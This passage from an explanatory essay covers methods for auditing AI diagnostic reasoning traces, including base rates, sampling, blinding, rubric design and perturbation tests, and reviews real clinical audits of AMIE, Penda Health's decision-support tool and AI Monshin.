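The model closed early in 40% of the cases it got wrong and 20% of the cases it got right. Because the right cases were nine times as numerous, only 40 of the 220 traces labeled as closing early (18%) ended in a wrong diagnosis. If the group had reviewed only the wrong diagnoses, it would have reported only the 40% figure, and readers would probably have concluded that closing early was a major cause of error and a strong warning sign.

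The label still has some value. Traces labelled for early closure were 2.4 times as likely to be wrong as unlabelled traces, which were wrong 7.7% of the time. A doctor who double-checked every labelled case would catch 40 of the 100 errors but would also recheck 180 correct diagnoses.

The table can also be used to estimate the most the group could gain by stopping the model from closing early. If the 220 labelled cases had the same error rate as the others, about 17 would still be wrong, so at most about 23 of the 100 errors would disappear, rather than all 40 in the labelled cases. The gain would be smaller if the labelled cases were harder than the rest.

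*An audit needs correct cases in the right proportion.* Reading all 900 correct traces would take a long time, so the group might compare a random 100 of them with the 100 wrong ones. It would find about 20 that closed early. Adding the 40 wrong traces that closed early gives 60, of which 67% are wrong. This figure is too high because the sample includes only one in nine of the correct traces. The group has to multiply the 20 by nine, which gives 180 correct traces and 40 wrong ones, so the true figure is 18%.

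*Hiding the outcome from reviewers.* Suppose reviewers who knew the outcomes labelled 60 of the wrong traces and 120 of the right ones as closing early. A labelled trace would then be wrong 33% of the time and an unlabelled one 4.9%. Closing early would appear to make an error almost seven times as likely, although the traces were the same. Blinding is imperfect, because an experienced doctor will recognise some wrong answers. The group could ask reviewers to guess whether each answer was right and check whether their labels depend on the guess.

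Before the group counts traces with this label, at least two reviewers should independently label the same sample, and the group should report kappa for this label alone. If the reviewers often disagree, another reviewer would have passed many of the 220 traces.

The group should find out what happened to the patients and count faults in the diagnostic process, wrong diagnoses and harm separately, because the 40 labelled errors could include most of the serious harm or almost none of it. Schiff and Leape, in *How Can We Make Diagnosis Safer?*, distinguish these three, which overlap only partly. A doctor may overlook a positive urine test in a patient who never becomes ill. Another patient may die of a heart attack that caused no symptoms for a doctor to miss.

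*The group could add a perturbation test.* For each of the 40 labelled errors, the group would return the model to the point just before it answered and insert the result of the test it had skipped. Suppose this corrects 25 of the diagnoses, while rerunning the model from the same point without the result corrects five. The missing result then accounts for about 20 of the 40 errors. In the others, the model would probably have been wrong even if it had kept looking. The group should also insert extra results in some of the correct cases, because they could lead the model away from the right answer.

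### Combining rubrics

The invented audit has only one label, but a real one would need to check for many omissions and mistakes. Jiang and colleagues propose combining the parts of existing rubrics that work. Graders would answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trace mentions the difference in blood pressure between the arms. Completeness and correctness would be scored separately, so thoroughness couldn't make up for false statements. More important items would carry more weight, and missing a critical one would cap the total. With that cap, the invented doctor's note that earned full marks on R-IDEA without mentioning a torn aorta would get a low score.

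They would also check whether the model keeps events in order and notices when a later record replaces an earlier one. For example, a suspected diagnosis from Monday may no longer apply after Wednesday's scan. They would leave faithfulness out of the score and test it separately by experiment.

The case for yes-or-no questions is reasonable but not settled. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which switching to yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among 12 model graders by 0.45. But that figure is raw agreement, and they cite another study of 21 model graders in which raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 33 to 41 percentage points. They therefore want every use of the rubric to report a chance-corrected figure. So far the combined rubric is a design, and nobody has shown that it is reliable or that high scores go with better diagnoses.

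Someone also has to choose the critical items before reading the traces. They could start from the short checklists that Schiff and Leape called for in 2012, one for each of the 20 or 30 most important symptoms. Each checklist would list the essential facts to collect, the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, the warning signs, the drugs that could be responsible, when to refer the patient and what follow-up instructions to give. For chest pain, the diagnoses would surely include a torn aorta, whether or not the patient in the audit turned out to have one.

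### Audits of AI with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used several of these methods on AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. One hundred patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though supervisors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something.

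Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the chart. AMIE had included it in its list for 88 of the 98 patients (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%). In a separate comparison, evaluators rated the lists and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners without knowing who had produced them. To hide the source, the researchers had cut the lists to equal length and put the plans into the same format. This seems to have worked, since evaluators guessed the source correctly only 59% of the time, not clearly better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the lists, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

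This blinding was incomplete because the clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it could have influenced their own list and the diagnosis they wrote in the chart. The internists who reviewed the chart would then have been grading AMIE against its own suggestion. The risk is greatest for the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test confirmed. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients, which may be due to that influence or to their illnesses being easier to diagnose.

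Brodeur and colleagues also logged AMIE's traces between turns. Another Gemini model extracted the diagnoses and their probabilities at each turn and scored them against the final diagnosis. This is close to what an auditor would need to detect early commitment and poor calibration. However, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients, so the overall results combine two models. Staff had also excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence about whether AMIE would miss an emergency such as a torn aorta.

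In Kenya, the clinic network Penda Health audited an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases from the first version, introduced in February 2024. The team concluded that the tool needed to step in at important decisions without overwhelming clinicians with alerts, and Penda released a new version in January 2025. Because the cases were selected at random, the audit could include good decisions as well as bad ones. But 100 cases are too few to rule out rare dangers. If the tool made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a sample of that size would have a 37% chance of containing none.

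*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* is an older example of combining a trigger with Safer Dx. It describes a study of AI Monshin, a tablet program that asks patients roughly 20 questions and gives the doctor ten possible diagnoses. The researchers used a later unplanned hospital stay as the trigger for selecting patients, then looked for errors with the Revised Safer Dx instrument. This kind of review evaluates the doctor and the program together. To find out how much the program contributed to an error, the researchers would have to know what the doctor would have diagnosed without its list.
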